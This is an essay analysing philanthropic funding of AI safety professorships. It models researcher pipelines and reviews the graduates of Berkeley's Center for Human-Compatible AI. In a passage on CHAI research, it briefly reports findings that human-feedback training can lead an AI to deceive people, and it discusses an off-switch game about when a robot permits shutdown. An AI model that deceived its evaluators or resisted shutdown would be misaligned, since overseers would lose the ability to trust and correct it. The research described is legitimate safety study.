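# Funding university professors to build the supply of AI safety researchers

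## What does funding a safety professor mean, and what is the argument for it?

AI safety researchers look for ways to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Part of their work is called alignment, which means getting such systems to pursue the aims people intend. Since the mid-2010s, some philanthropists have tried to enlarge this small profession by giving universities money for professors, their doctoral students, and research centres. Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, made several of the early gifts under its former name, Open Philanthropy.

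Funders call this field-building, an attempt to increase the number and quality of people who work on a subject. Professorships appeal to them because a professor can hold a post for thirty years or more and train new students throughout. The drawback is that the first doctoral students don't graduate until five to ten years after the donor commits the money.

### How a university lab works

Departments choose their own professors. A department advertises a post, a committee of its professors shortlists candidates, those candidates visit to present their research, and the department recommends one of them to the university's leadership. Donors can offer to pay for a post in a given subject, but universities keep control over who is hired. A computer science department with one opening may well prefer a database specialist to anyone who works on AI safety.

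The university normally pays the professor a secure salary. In the United States that salary often covers nine months of the year, and professors pay themselves for the summer out of research grants. Professors also have to raise grants to cover most of the lab's other costs, including students, postdoctoral researchers (people with a new doctorate on short contracts), computing and travel.

Doctoral students apply to a department, and their chances depend heavily on whether a professor there wants to supervise them. Students spend five or six years in the professor's lab in the United States, and three or four in Britain. Their fees and living allowance come from a fellowship, teaching work or the supervisor's grants, so a professor short of grant money takes fewer students.

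A new American professor usually starts on the tenure track, a probationary post of five to seven years. The university then reviews the professor's publications and teaching, asks outside experts for letters, and either grants tenure, which makes the post permanent, or ends the appointment. It can dismiss a tenured professor only on narrow grounds, such as serious misconduct or a financial emergency. Tenure mainly protects a professor's freedom to choose what to work on, including unfashionable problems. It doesn't pay for students, and professors don't have its protection before the review, which gives younger ones a reason to stay close to topics their reviewers already respect. British universities generally offer a permanent contract after probation, with weaker protection than American tenure.

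### What a donor can buy

An endowed chair is a professorship funded by the yearly income from an invested gift. The university spends a few per cent of the fund each year and keeps the rest invested, so the chair can outlast its first holder, which appeals to donors who think in decades. But a new chair doesn't always mean an additional professor, because universities often award one to somebody they already employ and use the freed salary money for other things. The chair's title also doesn't determine what its holder studies. Stuart Russell, co-author of one of the most widely used AI textbooks, was Smith-Zadeh Professor in Engineering at the University of California, Berkeley, when Open Philanthropy backed his safety work in 2016, and that title didn't require him to study safety. A donor who endows a chair in AI safety risks a later holder moving to other research.

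Start-up funds pay for a new professor's first students, staff and computing. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) grant report records such a grant, of up to $200,000, to David Krueger, whom the University of Cambridge had just appointed. His job offer came after many scholarship deadlines had passed, so that year's student applicants could not compete for most of the usual funding. The Cambridge group he was joining had about two graphics processors (the chips used to train neural networks) per student.

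Centre grants are larger, multi-year gifts to a research centre that involves several professors. Open Philanthropy recommended $5,555,550 over five years to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, led by Russell and involving seven other professors at Berkeley, Cornell and the University of Michigan.

A donor can also pay for the students of a professor who already has a job. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research charity, made a two-year grant to Michael Wellman, one of the Michigan professors, that covered part of his time, one graduate student, some of a senior scientist's time, travel and computing. Open Philanthropy later gave the Berkeley centre another $200,000 over two years for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers.

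Russell, Krueger and Wellman all had university posts before these gifts arrived. The gifts expanded their labs or freed more of their time for safety, but created no professorships. A donor can claim credit for the students a professor trains over thirty years only if the gift creates a post that the university would not otherwise have created, or draws the professor into the subject for good. A donor whose grant pays for two students can claim credit for those two, plus any effect the grant has on the professor's later choices.

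### Why funders wanted professors

In the mid-2010s, AI safety had money for posts but few people to fill them. *The Future of Humanity Institute Is Hiring!* (Conn, 2015) announced four postdoctoral posts at an Oxford institute that studied the long-term future of civilisation, and invited applicants from computer science, mathematics, economics, technology policy and philosophy. *If you’re an “AI safety lurker,” now would be a good time*, an appeal from about the same time reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, urged people who had followed the subject quietly to apply for such jobs. The repost has no byline, but the author is probably Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Oxford had already advertised one position a second time after finding no suitable candidate, and more openings were coming at Cambridge, Imperial College London and Berkeley. The appeal attributed the shortage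 to a lack of training, because no university had a graduate programme in long-term AI safety to produce a steady flow of experts.

Fixing that shortage required training applicants, because advertising more jobs would not have been enough. Professors are the people who train researchers. The case for funding them rests on five premises.

1. A professor trains one cohort of doctoral students after another, for as long as the post lasts.
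2. A professor adds courses, and so reaches students who never join the lab.
3. A professor's presence shifts what the department treats as normal work, which makes it easier for colleagues and later recruits to take up safety.
4. Some of the lab's graduates become professors and train students of their own.
5. Few of these people would have worked on AI safety without the funded position.

If all five premises hold, one gift adds many researchers, and the number keeps growing after the donor has stopped paying. The last premise determines how many of those researchers the gift actually added. If a lab trains twenty safety researchers and fifteen of them would have entered the field by another route, the donor has added five. The same discount applies to the students in the courses and to the graduates who become professors. Even if the premises hold, funding professors may not be the best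 use of the money, because a cheaper programme might add more people.

### The reasons Open Philanthropy gave in 2016

Holden Karnofsky, who helped found Open Philanthropy, explained the background to the Berkeley grant in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a post published the same year. He wanted leading AI researchers to take leading roles in thinking about risk, but thought the culture and institutions of AI research gave them little incentive to do so. He also thought philanthropy was unusually well placed to give steady support over many years while a field grows, and accepted that such work is slow. Universities are better suited to this kind of long-term support than most recipients.

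Open Philanthropy then gave three reasons for funding the centre. Researchers who were curious about AI safety would find it easier to learn about the subject and might build careers in it. Those who already cared about it could spend more time on it and do better work. And a well-funded centre at a major university would establish safety as an ordinary part of machine learning. The first and third reasons match premises in the list above, about recruiting new people and about what counts as normal work. The second concerns the output of people already in the field, so a centre could achieve it without adding any researchers. None of the three concerns courses or graduates who become professors.

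Much of the case was about Russell personally. Open Philanthropy judged him more focused on the risks it cared about than any comparably senior mainstream academic it knew of. It also understood that he would not announce such a centre without substantial new money, and it knew of no other likely donor in the near future. He had other support, including about $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, and he had applied for a large grant from the National Science Foundation, the American government's main funder of basic research. Open Philanthropy chose not to wait for that decision. These facts make it plausible that the centre would not have opened when it did without the gift, but we can infer little from them about what its students would have done otherwise.

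Open Philanthropy also had the impression, from an investigation still in progress, that funding new academic centres was "a very common part of successful philanthropic efforts to build new fields." This is only weak evidence that centres help, because they may have been just as common in efforts that failed. For example, if nine of ten successful efforts and thirty-six of forty failed ones had funded a centre, the success rate would be one in five with or without a centre.

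The investigation was apparently the one that Muehlhauser wrote up the following year in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017). He concluded that the obvious methods of building an academic field, including professorships and centres, "often work." He chose his cases partly for their similarity to AI safety as it stood in mid-2016 and partly for the quality of the available histories. Many candidates came from existing collections of philanthropic case studies, which probably favour successes, though he did include some fields whose growth had stalled. He acknowledged that he had studied only bioethics fairly thoroughly and had looked at the other fields more quickly. His report gives funders good reason to try professorships, but they can't use it to estimate the odds of success.

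A year after the Berkeley grant, Dewey (2017), Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI, described the practical difficulty as a chicken-and-egg problem in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*. A research field needs professors who can host students, students who want to work on the problems, and workshops where both can meet, and each is hard to get without the others. Grants to professors get around this, according to Dewey, because a typical academic grant pays for part of a professor's time and much of the time of several students, and professors and students organise most of the workshops. He thought the approach suited technical research in particular, since machine learning departments already had people with the right skills. He could name no academic field that already had the people he needed to study how governments and companies should respond to advanced AI.

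### The reasons the Long-Term Future Fund gave in 2021

Adam Gleave, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants from large and small donations, wrote the fund's case for Krueger's lab at Cambridge. He thought that by 2021 Berkeley had the only academic lab with a critical mass of people doing technical safety work. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Start-up funds for computing resources*, a later summary by the same grant-making team, describes the hope that a professor who runs a safety lab could bring "a steady pipeline of new safety researchers."

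Gleave is more careful about who would be in the pipeline. He thought the most direct benefit would go to doctoral students who already cared about safety but too often ended up in labs that worked on something else. A safety lab would let them start at once, and he estimated that this would save each of them six months to a year of reading and thinking after graduation. Most of these students would work on AI safety even without the funded position, so they are not counterfactual researchers. Ten of them would save five to ten years of work in total, while one student who came to safety through the lab, and would otherwise have worked on something else, would add a whole thirty-year career.

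Gleave also saw that second kind of benefit, and called it perhaps the largest and one of the more uncertain. Many people in AI safety had come to it through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers. A Cambridge professor could recruit from the much larger pool of students outside that movement, and could change the minds of senior colleagues. Gleave thought the choice of university mattered. He wrote that most of the best academic AI research happened at the top twenty or so universities, and he expected both the applicants and the lab's influence to fall off sharply beyond them.

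He also worried that supervision might soon stop being scarce, because senior safety researchers were graduating in growing numbers and many wanted to become professors. Krueger's lab would then matter less than he hoped. The same concern weakens the general argument for funding professors. As more graduates of safety labs become professors, students can find supervisors elsewhere more easily, and each additional professor makes less difference. Gleave thought the grant "(barely) clears the bar" based on what it would achieve before supervision stopped being scarce.

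In the same report, Gleave guessed that grants to individual doctoral students had usually helped them start sooner and seldom changed their careers, because talented students tend to find funding somewhere. Labs can find other donors too. Gleave expected the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder in the field, to want to support Krueger, and arranged for up to $120,000 of the $200,000 to be returned if it did. The fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists $1,000,000 for the lab from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Since that was five times the size of the earlier grant, the earlier grant did more to help Krueger start sooner than to make the lab possible.

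### Which premises can evidence settle?

Public records provide much of the evidence on two of them, training doctoral students and teaching courses. Universities publish doctoral theses with the supervisor's name, and most graduates' later jobs are easy to find, so anyone can count how many students a professor has trained, how many now work on AI safety and how many have become professors. Course catalogues show whether a safety course exists and whether it continues after its founder leaves, but not how many of its students went on to work in the field.

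A safety professor's effect on what a department treats as normal is harder to measure. Job advertisements, tenure decisions and the topics of colleagues' papers give some indication, but interest in AI safety has grown almost everywhere since 2016, so the department would probably have changed somewhat anyway. Comparing it with similar departments that never hired a safety professor would help separate the professor's effect from the wider trend.

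No record shows what a safety lab's students would have done otherwise. Researchers can survey them, but the answers depend on memory and politeness. A better test would be to follow applicants whom the lab narrowly rejected. If most of them end up in AI safety anyway, the lab is adding few people to the field, however many safety researchers it graduates. When it made its 2016 grant, Open Philanthropy forecast a 50 per cent chance that within two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and would have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of its technical advisers. Both could happen without the centre drawing anyone new into the field.

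## How many researchers does one position add, and how long does it take?

A professor takes on doctoral students in cohorts, a cohort being the students who enter the lab in the same year, and each cohort leaves several years later. Four quantities determine how many people the post adds to AI safety this way:

- *n*, the number of students the professor admits each year;
- *T*, the number of years a doctorate takes;
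- *f*, the share of graduates who go on to work on AI safety;
- *c*, the share of those safety researchers who would not have entered the field without the funded position.

Once the first cohort has finished, the post adds *n* × *f* × *c* counterfactual researchers a year. The first arrive after *T* plus the hiring delay, which is the time before the professor can admit anyone. People who come to AI safety through the professor's courses, or through colleagues the professor influences, would add to this total.

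### A worked example

Suppose a professor starts in year 1 and admits two students at the start of every year from year 2. Doctorates take five years and nobody drops out. Half the graduates go into AI safety, and half of those would have done something else without the lab, so *f* and *c* are both one half. The lab will eventually add 2 × ½ × ½, or half a counterfactual researcher, each year.

By the end of year 5 the lab has four cohorts of two students, which have completed four, three, two and one years of research. That makes 20 student-years and no graduates. The first two students finish at the end of year 6. By the end of year 10 the lab has produced 10 graduates, of whom five work on safety and 2.5 would not have done so without the position. By the end of year 20 it has produced 30 graduates, including 7.5 who work on safety only because of the position. The fractions are averages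 over many such labs.

Counting researchers doesn't show how late the benefit comes, because someone who graduates in year 19 has hardly begun work by year 20. Person-years, each equal to one person working full time for a year, account for this. By the end of year 10, the five cohorts that have graduated have worked for four, three, two, one and zero years, which adds up to ten. Each cohort contains half a counterfactual researcher, so the total is 5 person-years. By the end of year 20, there are fifteen such cohorts, with between fourteen and zero years of work each. Those years add up to 105, so the total is 52.5 person-years.

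By the end of year *Y*, the professor has produced *n*(*Y* − *T*) graduates, and the counterfactual graduates have worked *nfc*(*Y* − *T*)(*Y* − *T* − 1)/2 person-years. Both formulas assume a one-year hiring delay and apply once *Y* exceeds *T*.

| End of year | Student-years of research | Graduates | Counterfactual safety researchers | Person-years they have worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
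| 10 | 70 | 10 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 15 | 120 | 20 | 5 | 22.5 |
| 20 | 170 | 30 | 7.5 | 52.5 |
| 30 | 270 | 50 | 12.5 | 150 |

Between year 10 and year 20, the number of counterfactual researchers triples, while the total work they have done grows more than tenfold. A donor who expects AI to transform research within ten years would therefore give little weight to most of this table.

Students do most of the lab's research for a long time. The 170 student-years overstate what they add, because some students would have done similar work in another safety lab and first-year students are still learning to do research. But even if we count only half of those years, the counterfactual graduates don't overtake the students until year 28. So for its first two decades, the post seems to do more to fund student research than to supply trained staff to other organisations.

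By year 20, the position has also trained another 7.5 safety researchers who would have entered the field anyway. Gleave estimates that a safety lab saves such students six months to a year each, which adds roughly 4 to 7.5 person-years to the 52.5.

### How the answer changes with the assumptions

| Change from the example | Counterfactual researchers, year 10 | Person-years, year 10 | Counterfactual researchers, year 20 | Person-years, year 20 |
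|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 52.5 |
| One student a year | 1.25 | 2.5 | 3.75 | 26.25 |
| Three students a year | 3.75 | 7.5 | 11.25 | 78.75 |
| *f* = 0.8 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 84 |
| *c* = 0.2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 21 |
| Six-year doctorates | 2 | 3 | 7 | 45.5 |
| One student a year, *c* = 0.2, six-year doctorates | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 9.1 |
| Three students a year, *f* = 0.8 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 126 |

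Because *n*, *f* and *c* are multiplied together, halving any of them halves the result. Adding a year to the doctorate cuts total person-years by 40 per cent at year 10 but only 13 per cent at year 20, so its length matters mainly to donors who want results soon.

The last two rows differ by a factor of fourteen at year 20, though neither uses extreme assumptions. Much of the uncertainty comes from *c*. Gleave expected that most of Krueger's students would already care about safety, which suggests that *c* is below one half, at least for the early cohorts.

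The value of *c* is also unlikely to stay constant as other labs and training programmes open. Suppose it falls steadily from 0.5 for the first cohort of graduates to 0.2 for the cohort that finishes in year 20. The lab then adds 5.25 researchers rather than 7.5, and 42.75 person-years rather than 52.5. Person-years fall proportionally less because the early graduates, who are the most likely to be counterfactual, have also worked the longest.

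The example also assumes that every graduate stays in the field. *A Population Model for the Academic Ecosystem* (2015) analyzed computer scientists who published between 1960 and 2009. After the first year, their career lengths fit a pattern in which about one researcher in twenty stops publishing each year. If safety researchers left their field at that rate, the 52.5 person-years by year 20 would fall to about 43. The comparison is loose because people may stop publishing but continue safety research at an AI company, or leave safety research and keep publishing on other subjects.

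### How long doctorates take, and how many students a professor trains

Five years is slightly too short for an American doctorate. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), a federal agency, surveys everyone who earns a research doctorate in the United States. According to its *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients, statistical profile by sex*, the median computer science graduate of 2024 finished 5.7 years after starting the doctoral programme, at age 30.4. The median time was the same in NCSES figures for 2023.

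The median is 6.8 years when measured from the start of any graduate study. That includes time many students spend on a master's degree elsewhere before they join the lab, so 5.7 is the better value for *T*. With *T* at 5.7, the first students graduate in the second half of year 7 rather than at the end of year 6.

Even 5.7 years may be a little low for a newly admitted student. NCSES calculates it from people who finished. When programmes are growing, fast finishers are overrepresented among each year's graduates, because the slower students from the recent, larger cohorts are still enrolled. Six years is a reasonable round number for planning. British doctorates are shorter, so a new lab there could produce its first graduates by the end of year 4 or 5.

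The assumption that the professor graduates two students a year needs a larger correction. In the Computing Research Association's annual Taulbee Survey of North American computing departments, the median programme awarded about 0.45 doctorates per tenure-track post in 2025, less than a quarter of the assumed rate.

Research on academic careers leads to a similar estimate. In *Competition for engineering tenure-track faculty positions in the United States*, Roy, Velasco and Edwards (2024) divided the number of doctorates awarded each year by the number of tenured and tenure-track professors, then multiplied by 20, their estimate of the average career length in years. Their figures for computer science in 2018–2021 imply about eight graduates per professor. The professor in the example would admit roughly one student every two years to produce eight graduates in 20 years. With *f* and *c*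 still at one half, the lab would add two counterfactual researchers by year 20, who would together have worked 14 person-years by then.

That is probably too pessimistic for the professors safety funders choose. The average covers every kind of computer scientist, including theorists who work mostly alone and professors at departments with few doctoral students. AI is also a popular specialty, and a gift can pay for students the professor could not otherwise afford. But a donor who plans on thirty graduates in twenty years is assuming an unusually productive lab, and should check whether the department can supply that many good students. Unlike the example, the averages count only completed doctorates, so they already allow for students who drop out.

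Admissions can also fall for reasons unrelated to the professor. New doctoral enrolment in computer science fell by 15 per cent between 2024 and 2025 in the departments that the Computing Research Association tracks over time. The same departments awarded a record number of computer science doctorates in 2025, because the large cohorts of 2020 to 2022 were finishing. A lab that admits fewer students this year can therefore keep graduating as many as before until about 2031.

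### Where new AI doctorates go to work

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly collection of AI statistics, uses Taulbee Survey data on the jobs of new AI PhDs. In 2024, 62.75 per cent of those who stayed in the United States and Canada went into industry, 31.59 per cent into academia and 1.96 per cent into government. The report's text gives the industry share as 65 per cent. Both figures describe the same 288 people, but the higher one leaves out graduates who were self-employed, unemployed or in some other kind of job.

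The 65 per cent figure for industry's share is down from 77 per cent in 2022. Stanford HAI treats the fall as evidence against the common view that companies are draining universities of AI experts. The number of new doctorate holders going into industry barely changed, from 280 to 288, while the number going into academia rose from 79 to 145.

There are two reasons not to read much into that rise. First, it may already have reversed. Industry's share of all new computing doctorates fell to 54.8 per cent in 2024 and then recovered to 61.4 per cent in 2025, according to the Computing Research Association, though AI graduates may not have followed the same path. Second, most academic jobs for new graduates are not professorships. Of the 145 AI graduates who took academic jobs in the United States and Canada, 62 became postdoctoral researchers and only 38 joined the tenure track in a department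 that grants doctorates (Siek and Batten 2025, *Taulbee Survey 2024*).

Neither Stanford HAI nor the Computing Research Association records whether graduates work on safety, so their data can't be used to calculate *f*. A graduate who joins an AI company may work on alignment or on advertising. But if 62.75 per cent of a lab's graduates go into industry, *f* can reach one half only if at least a fifth of them do safety work there, even if every other graduate works on safety. If, more realistically, two-fifths of the industry graduates and three-quarters of the rest work on safety, *f* is 0.53. One half is therefore a plausible guess for a lab that focuses on safety, but looks high for one where safety is a sideline. A better estimate would require tracing the graduates of particular labs.

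The job figures also have gaps. The Computing Research Association gets its information from departments, which often lose touch with their graduates. Only half of the departments it approached for the 2024 survey replied, compared with 83 per cent in 2004. NCSES asks the graduates themselves, and its response rate is consistently above 90 per cent, according to the National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025).

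NCSES's *Computer and information sciences research doctorate recipients, postgraduation plans by sex* shows a similar pattern. Of the 2024 computer science graduates who described their plans, 54.9 per cent had a definite job, 21.6 per cent had a postdoctoral post, and most of the others were still looking. Of those with jobs, 66.4 per cent were going into industry and 28 per cent into academia. NCSES asks about plans at graduation, so the figures don't include later moves, such as moves into safety.

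### The separate delays

"Five to ten years" bundles together several delays, and different donors will care about different ones.

A university usually advertises a post about a year before the new professor arrives, and a search that ends without an appointment adds another year. Every date in the example is therefore a year or two later if we count from the donor's commitment. A donor who pays for an existing professor's students avoids this delay.

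The professor can publish papers from year 1, although that work would probably have appeared anyway. Students admitted at the start of year 2 typically need a year or more for courses and a first project, so their first papers appear in year 3 or 4. By the end of year 4, the lab in the example has done 12 student-years of research. A donor who mainly wants research results rather than new researchers therefore waits three or four years, which isn't much longer than for many research grants.

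The first graduates finish at the end of year 6 if their doctorates take five years, or at the end of year 7 if they take six. They are ready to do research, but few can yet direct other people's research.

Team leaders take longer to produce, especially in universities. A company that is expanding its safety team might put a strong graduate in charge of a few people within two or three years, around year 9 in the example. Roy and colleagues cite a finding that about a third of postdoctoral researchers in the physical sciences and engineering get a tenure-track post within five or six years of their doctorates, which would be year 11 or 12 for the lab's first graduates. If AI safety is short of people who can lead research, rather than carry it out, funding a professorship today will do little to fix that for a decade.

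The last researchers to be added are those graduates' own students. A graduate who went straight into a professorship at the end of year 6 would start in year 7, admit students from year 8, and see the first of them graduate at the end of year 12. A two-year postdoctoral post would delay that first graduation to the end of year 14, and six-year doctorates in both labs would delay it further, to the end of year 16.

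### What a second generation adds

Graduates who become professors train a second generation of researchers. How many researchers this adds, and how soon, depends mainly on how many graduates get professorships.

Roy and colleagues' figures imply that about one in eight computer science graduates becomes a professor. Each professor trains about eight graduates, and if the number of posts stays constant, there is a post for only one of them on average. Job data give a similar figure. Of the 2024 AI graduates whose destinations Siek and Batten could establish, 9 per cent went directly to the tenure track in a doctoral department and 14 per cent took postdoctoral posts in one. If a third of those postdocs later become professors, the total is between 13 and 14 per cent.

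Reithmeier, O'Leary and colleagues (2019) report a higher figure in *The 10,000 PhDs project at the University of Toronto*. They searched the internet for 10,886 people who had earned doctorates there between 2000 and 2015 and found 26 per cent in tenure-track professorships. This figure is better treated as an upper limit for AI, because it covers every discipline, and historians, for example, have fewer well-paid alternatives to a university career than AI researchers.

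At a rate of one professor per eight graduates, the example lab, which graduates two people a year, produces one professor every four years. Only a quarter of its graduates are counterfactual safety researchers, so if they are as likely as the others to become professors, the lab produces one counterfactual safety professor every sixteen years. By the end of year 20, it has graduated, on average, slightly less than one future counterfactual safety professor.

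Suppose each of these new professors spends two years in a postdoctoral post, then runs a lab like the first one, with two students a year and with *f* and *c* at one half. Their labs add the following numbers of counterfactual researchers, on top of those from the original lab:

| End of year | From the original lab | From second-generation labs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 15 | 5 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 7.5 | 0.9 |
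| 30 | 12.5 | 4.8 |

The second generation adds almost nothing by year 15 and about an eighth more by year 20. It becomes substantial only near the end of the original professor's career. These estimates are generous, because every new professor in the table has a lab about four times as productive as the average one. If the new labs are average, they add 0.2 researchers by year 20 and 1.3 by year 30. New professors in the table also train students at the full rate from their second year, whereas *A Population Model for the Academic Ecosystem* found that computer scientists become steadily more likely to bring new researchers into the field as they get older.

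Graduates of strong universities are more likely to become professors. Roy and colleagues cite research showing that a fifth of American universities trained nearly 80 per cent of the tenure-track professors hired between 2011 and 2020. A safety lab at one of those universities might place one in four of its graduates in professorships rather than one in eight, which would double the figures in the second column to 1.8 by year 20 and 9.6 by year 30. This also supports Gleave's preference for the top twenty or so universities.

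The number of academic posts limits growth beyond the first lab. When departments aren't growing, a safety graduate can become a professor only by getting a post that would otherwise have gone to someone in another specialty, so departments have to want safety researchers. A donor who funds one professor has no control over whether they do, and won't find out for at least a decade.

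## What has the Center for Human-Compatible AI produced since 2016?

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, which Open Philanthropy helped launch in August 2016, is the longest-running test of whether funding professors increases the supply of AI safety researchers. In the ten years since, students who joined after the launch have had time to graduate, and some earlier graduates have had time to set up their own labs. The test is imperfect because the grants went to established professors and created no new posts.

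### The grants and the forecast

Open Philanthropy has recommended three grants to the centre. The launch grant of $5,555,550 came to about $1.1 million a year. A $200,000 supplement followed in November 2019, according to *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* by Good Ventures, a foundation that pays for many of Open Philanthropy's grants. The renewal was $11,955,246 over five years, or about $2.4 million a year, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*.

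The three grants total $17.7 million. Open Philanthropy revised the renewal figure in April 2024. *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, gives a total of just over $17.1 million by June 2022, so the revision apparently added about $600,000.

According to Open Philanthropy, Russell estimated in 2016 that a fully funded centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and later about $7 million a year. Even the renewal covers only about a third of that $7 million a year.

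Open Philanthropy forecast a 50 per cent chance that in August 2018 the centre would be spending $2 million a year and be well regarded. It doesn't appear to have published the outcome. If the centre spent the launch grant evenly, it needed another $900,000 a year to reach the spending target. Russell had about $2.1 million from other sources in 2016, but most of it was already allocated or soon would be.

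The reputation condition looks easier to meet. Open Philanthropy gave the centre more money in 2019 and more than doubled its yearly support in 2021. It probably wouldn't have done this if all its advisers thought poorly of the work. But both decisions came after the deadline, and they don't show what the centre was spending in 2018.

### What the students worked on

In the worked example above, most of a lab's contribution in its first two decades was student research. Much of CHAI's research starts from an objection to how AI systems are usually built. Engineers give a system a fixed objective to pursue as well as it can, which is dangerous if they have left something out. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then a doctoral student, and his advisers proposed an alternative, in which a person and a robot both work towards the person's goals but only the person knows what those goals are. The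 robot has to learn them from the person's behaviour, and the person can speed this up by teaching. CHAI's researchers now call this an assistance game.

In 2017 Hadfield-Menell and his advisers used a similar idea to study when a robot would let a person switch it off. Suppose an action is equally likely to bring the robot's owner a benefit worth 10 or to do damage worth 6. Acting immediately is worth 2 on average (half of 10 minus half of 6), and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits for the owner to decide, the owner allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad, so waiting is worth 5 on average.

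More generally, if *U* is the unknown value of the action, waiting is worth the average of max(*U*, 0), which is at least as large as both 0 and the average of *U*. A robot that is certain of *U* gains nothing by waiting. The argument assumes that the owner judges correctly, and a robot has less reason to wait if its owner often makes mistakes.

Some projects drew on several of the centre's labs. Earlier methods for solving assistance games assumed that the person was perfectly rational and had agreed a plan with the robot in advance. Jaime Fernández Fisac, who studied robot control, and Vael Gates, whose adviser was the psychologist Tom Griffiths, worked with Hadfield-Menell and others on a more realistic version. In this version, the person acts partly to teach the robot, and the robot takes this into account. Their results suggest that such robots collaborate better. A grant for one professor's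 students would have been less likely to bring these people together.

Later work looked for weaknesses in existing methods and systems. Adam Gleave and Michael Dennis were on a team that beat Go programs stronger than any human player. Russell (2023) writes in *Progress Report* that the team won with a silly strategy that no human would fall for. Scott Emmons, another of Russell's students, helped show how training an AI system on human feedback can lead it to deceive people when it sees more than they do.

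In *CHAI Progress Report*, Russell (2022) counted 54 papers between July 2020 and December 2021. In his 2023 report, he counted 32 papers by student researchers over twelve months. Neither total shows how many papers would have appeared without the centre. The 2023 publication list also includes work far from AI safety, such as a centre research fellow's paper on diagnosing hepatitis B.

### Where the graduates went

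The table below combines CHAI's *Our People* directory with Russell's two progress reports and a list of this year's graduates from Berkeley's wider AI research lab (BAIR, 2026). Dashes mark details missing from all four sources. The last column is a judgement based on each person's job and research interests.

| Name | Started | Finished | First job | Latest known job | Safety research now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
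| Dorsa Sadigh | 2012 | 2017 | — | Professor, Stanford | Unclear |
| Jaime Fernández Fisac | 2013 | 2018 | Waymo | Professor, Princeton | Unclear |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | 2013 | 2020 | Professor, MIT | Same | Yes |
| Rohin Shah | 2014 | 2020 | DeepMind | Google DeepMind, safety team | Yes |
| Thomas Krendl Gilbert | 2015 | 2021 | Postdoc, Cornell Tech | Chief executive, Hortus AI | Unclear |
| Michael Dennis | 2016 | 2023 | DeepMind | Google DeepMind | Unclear |
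| Vael Gates | 2016 | 2021 | Postdoc, Stanford | Head of community, FAR AI | No |
| Thanard Kurutach | 2016 | 2021 | Cruise | Same | No |
| Adam Gleave | 2017 | 2023 | Founder, FAR AI | Same | Yes |
| Smitha Milli | 2017 | 2022 | Postdoc | Meta | Unclear |
| Dan Hendrycks | 2018 | 2022 | Center for AI Safety | Director, Center for AI Safety | Yes |
| Sam Toyer | 2018 | 2024 | — | OpenAI, safety team | Yes |
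| Olivia Watkins | 2019 | 2024 | — | OpenAI | Unclear |
| Jessy Lin | 2020 | 2026 | — | — | — |
| Hanlin Zhu | 2021 | 2026 | OpenAI | Same | No |
| Niklas Lauffer | 2021 | 2026 | Google DeepMind | Same | Yes |
| Andrea Bajcsy | — | 2022 or 2023 | Professor, Carnegie Mellon | Same | Unclear |
| Paria Rashidinejad | — | 2022 or 2023 | Postdoc, Berkeley | Postdoc, CHAI | Unclear |
| Scott Emmons | — | — | — | Google DeepMind | Yes |
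| Karthika Mohan (postdoc) | 2017 | 2021 | Professor, Oregon State | Same | Unclear |
| Erdem Bıyık (postdoc) | 2022 | 2023 | Professor, Southern California | Same | Unclear |
| Alex Turner (postdoc) | 2022 | 2023 | — | Google DeepMind, alignment team | Yes |

By 2022, five of the centre's students had completed doctorates and taken jobs at DeepMind, MIT, Cornell Tech, Stanford and Cruise, a self-driving car company. Russell gave the number as six that year, but he included Mohan, who went to Oregon State. She already had a doctorate from the University of California, Los Angeles, when she joined the centre, and CHAI called her a postdoc when it announced her new job.

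Russell also wrote that Fisac started at Princeton in July 2021, but an earlier CHAI announcement gives the summer of 2020. The earlier date is almost certainly right, because CHAI described Fisac as already in his post when Hadfield-Menell had yet to start at MIT, which he did in July 2021. Russell's report probably gave Hadfield-Menell's starting date for Fisac by mistake.

It's also hard to say exactly who counts as a CHAI student. Russell named Bajcsy among the graduates of 2022–23, but the directory doesn't list her as an alumna. He left out Hendrycks and Milli, who finished in 2022, possibly in the four months that neither of his reports covers. The directory still lists Zhu, Lin and Lauffer as current students, but Zhu and Lin appear in *Ph.D. Dissertations* (2026), a list of this year's Berkeley theses, and Lauffer is in BAIR's graduating class. Some of the other jobs in the table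 may be out of date too.

The table leaves out two former students because it isn't clear whether they finished their doctorates. Daniel Filan is a research manager at MATS, a programme that trains new safety researchers, and Lawrence Chan works at METR, which tests what AI models can do.

Seven of the nineteen doctoral graduates clearly do safety research. Four work at AI companies, Gleave and Hendrycks run safety organisations, and Hadfield-Menell is a professor. Emmons's and Lauffer's research interests include safety, though their job titles don't mention it.

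Eight more are hard to classify. Sadigh, Fisac and Bajcsy work on robots that interact safely with people, which may or may not help with more capable AI. Milli and Gilbert study AI's effects on society. Dennis and Watkins have company jobs that could involve safety. Rashidinejad works with Russell but has published mainly on how AI systems learn from recorded data.

For CHAI, *f* (the share of graduates who work on AI safety) is 42 per cent if we count the seven researchers and Gates, who works for a safety organisation but not as a researcher. If we also count all eight unclear cases, it is 84 per cent. The guess of one half falls within this range, which is too wide to confirm it.

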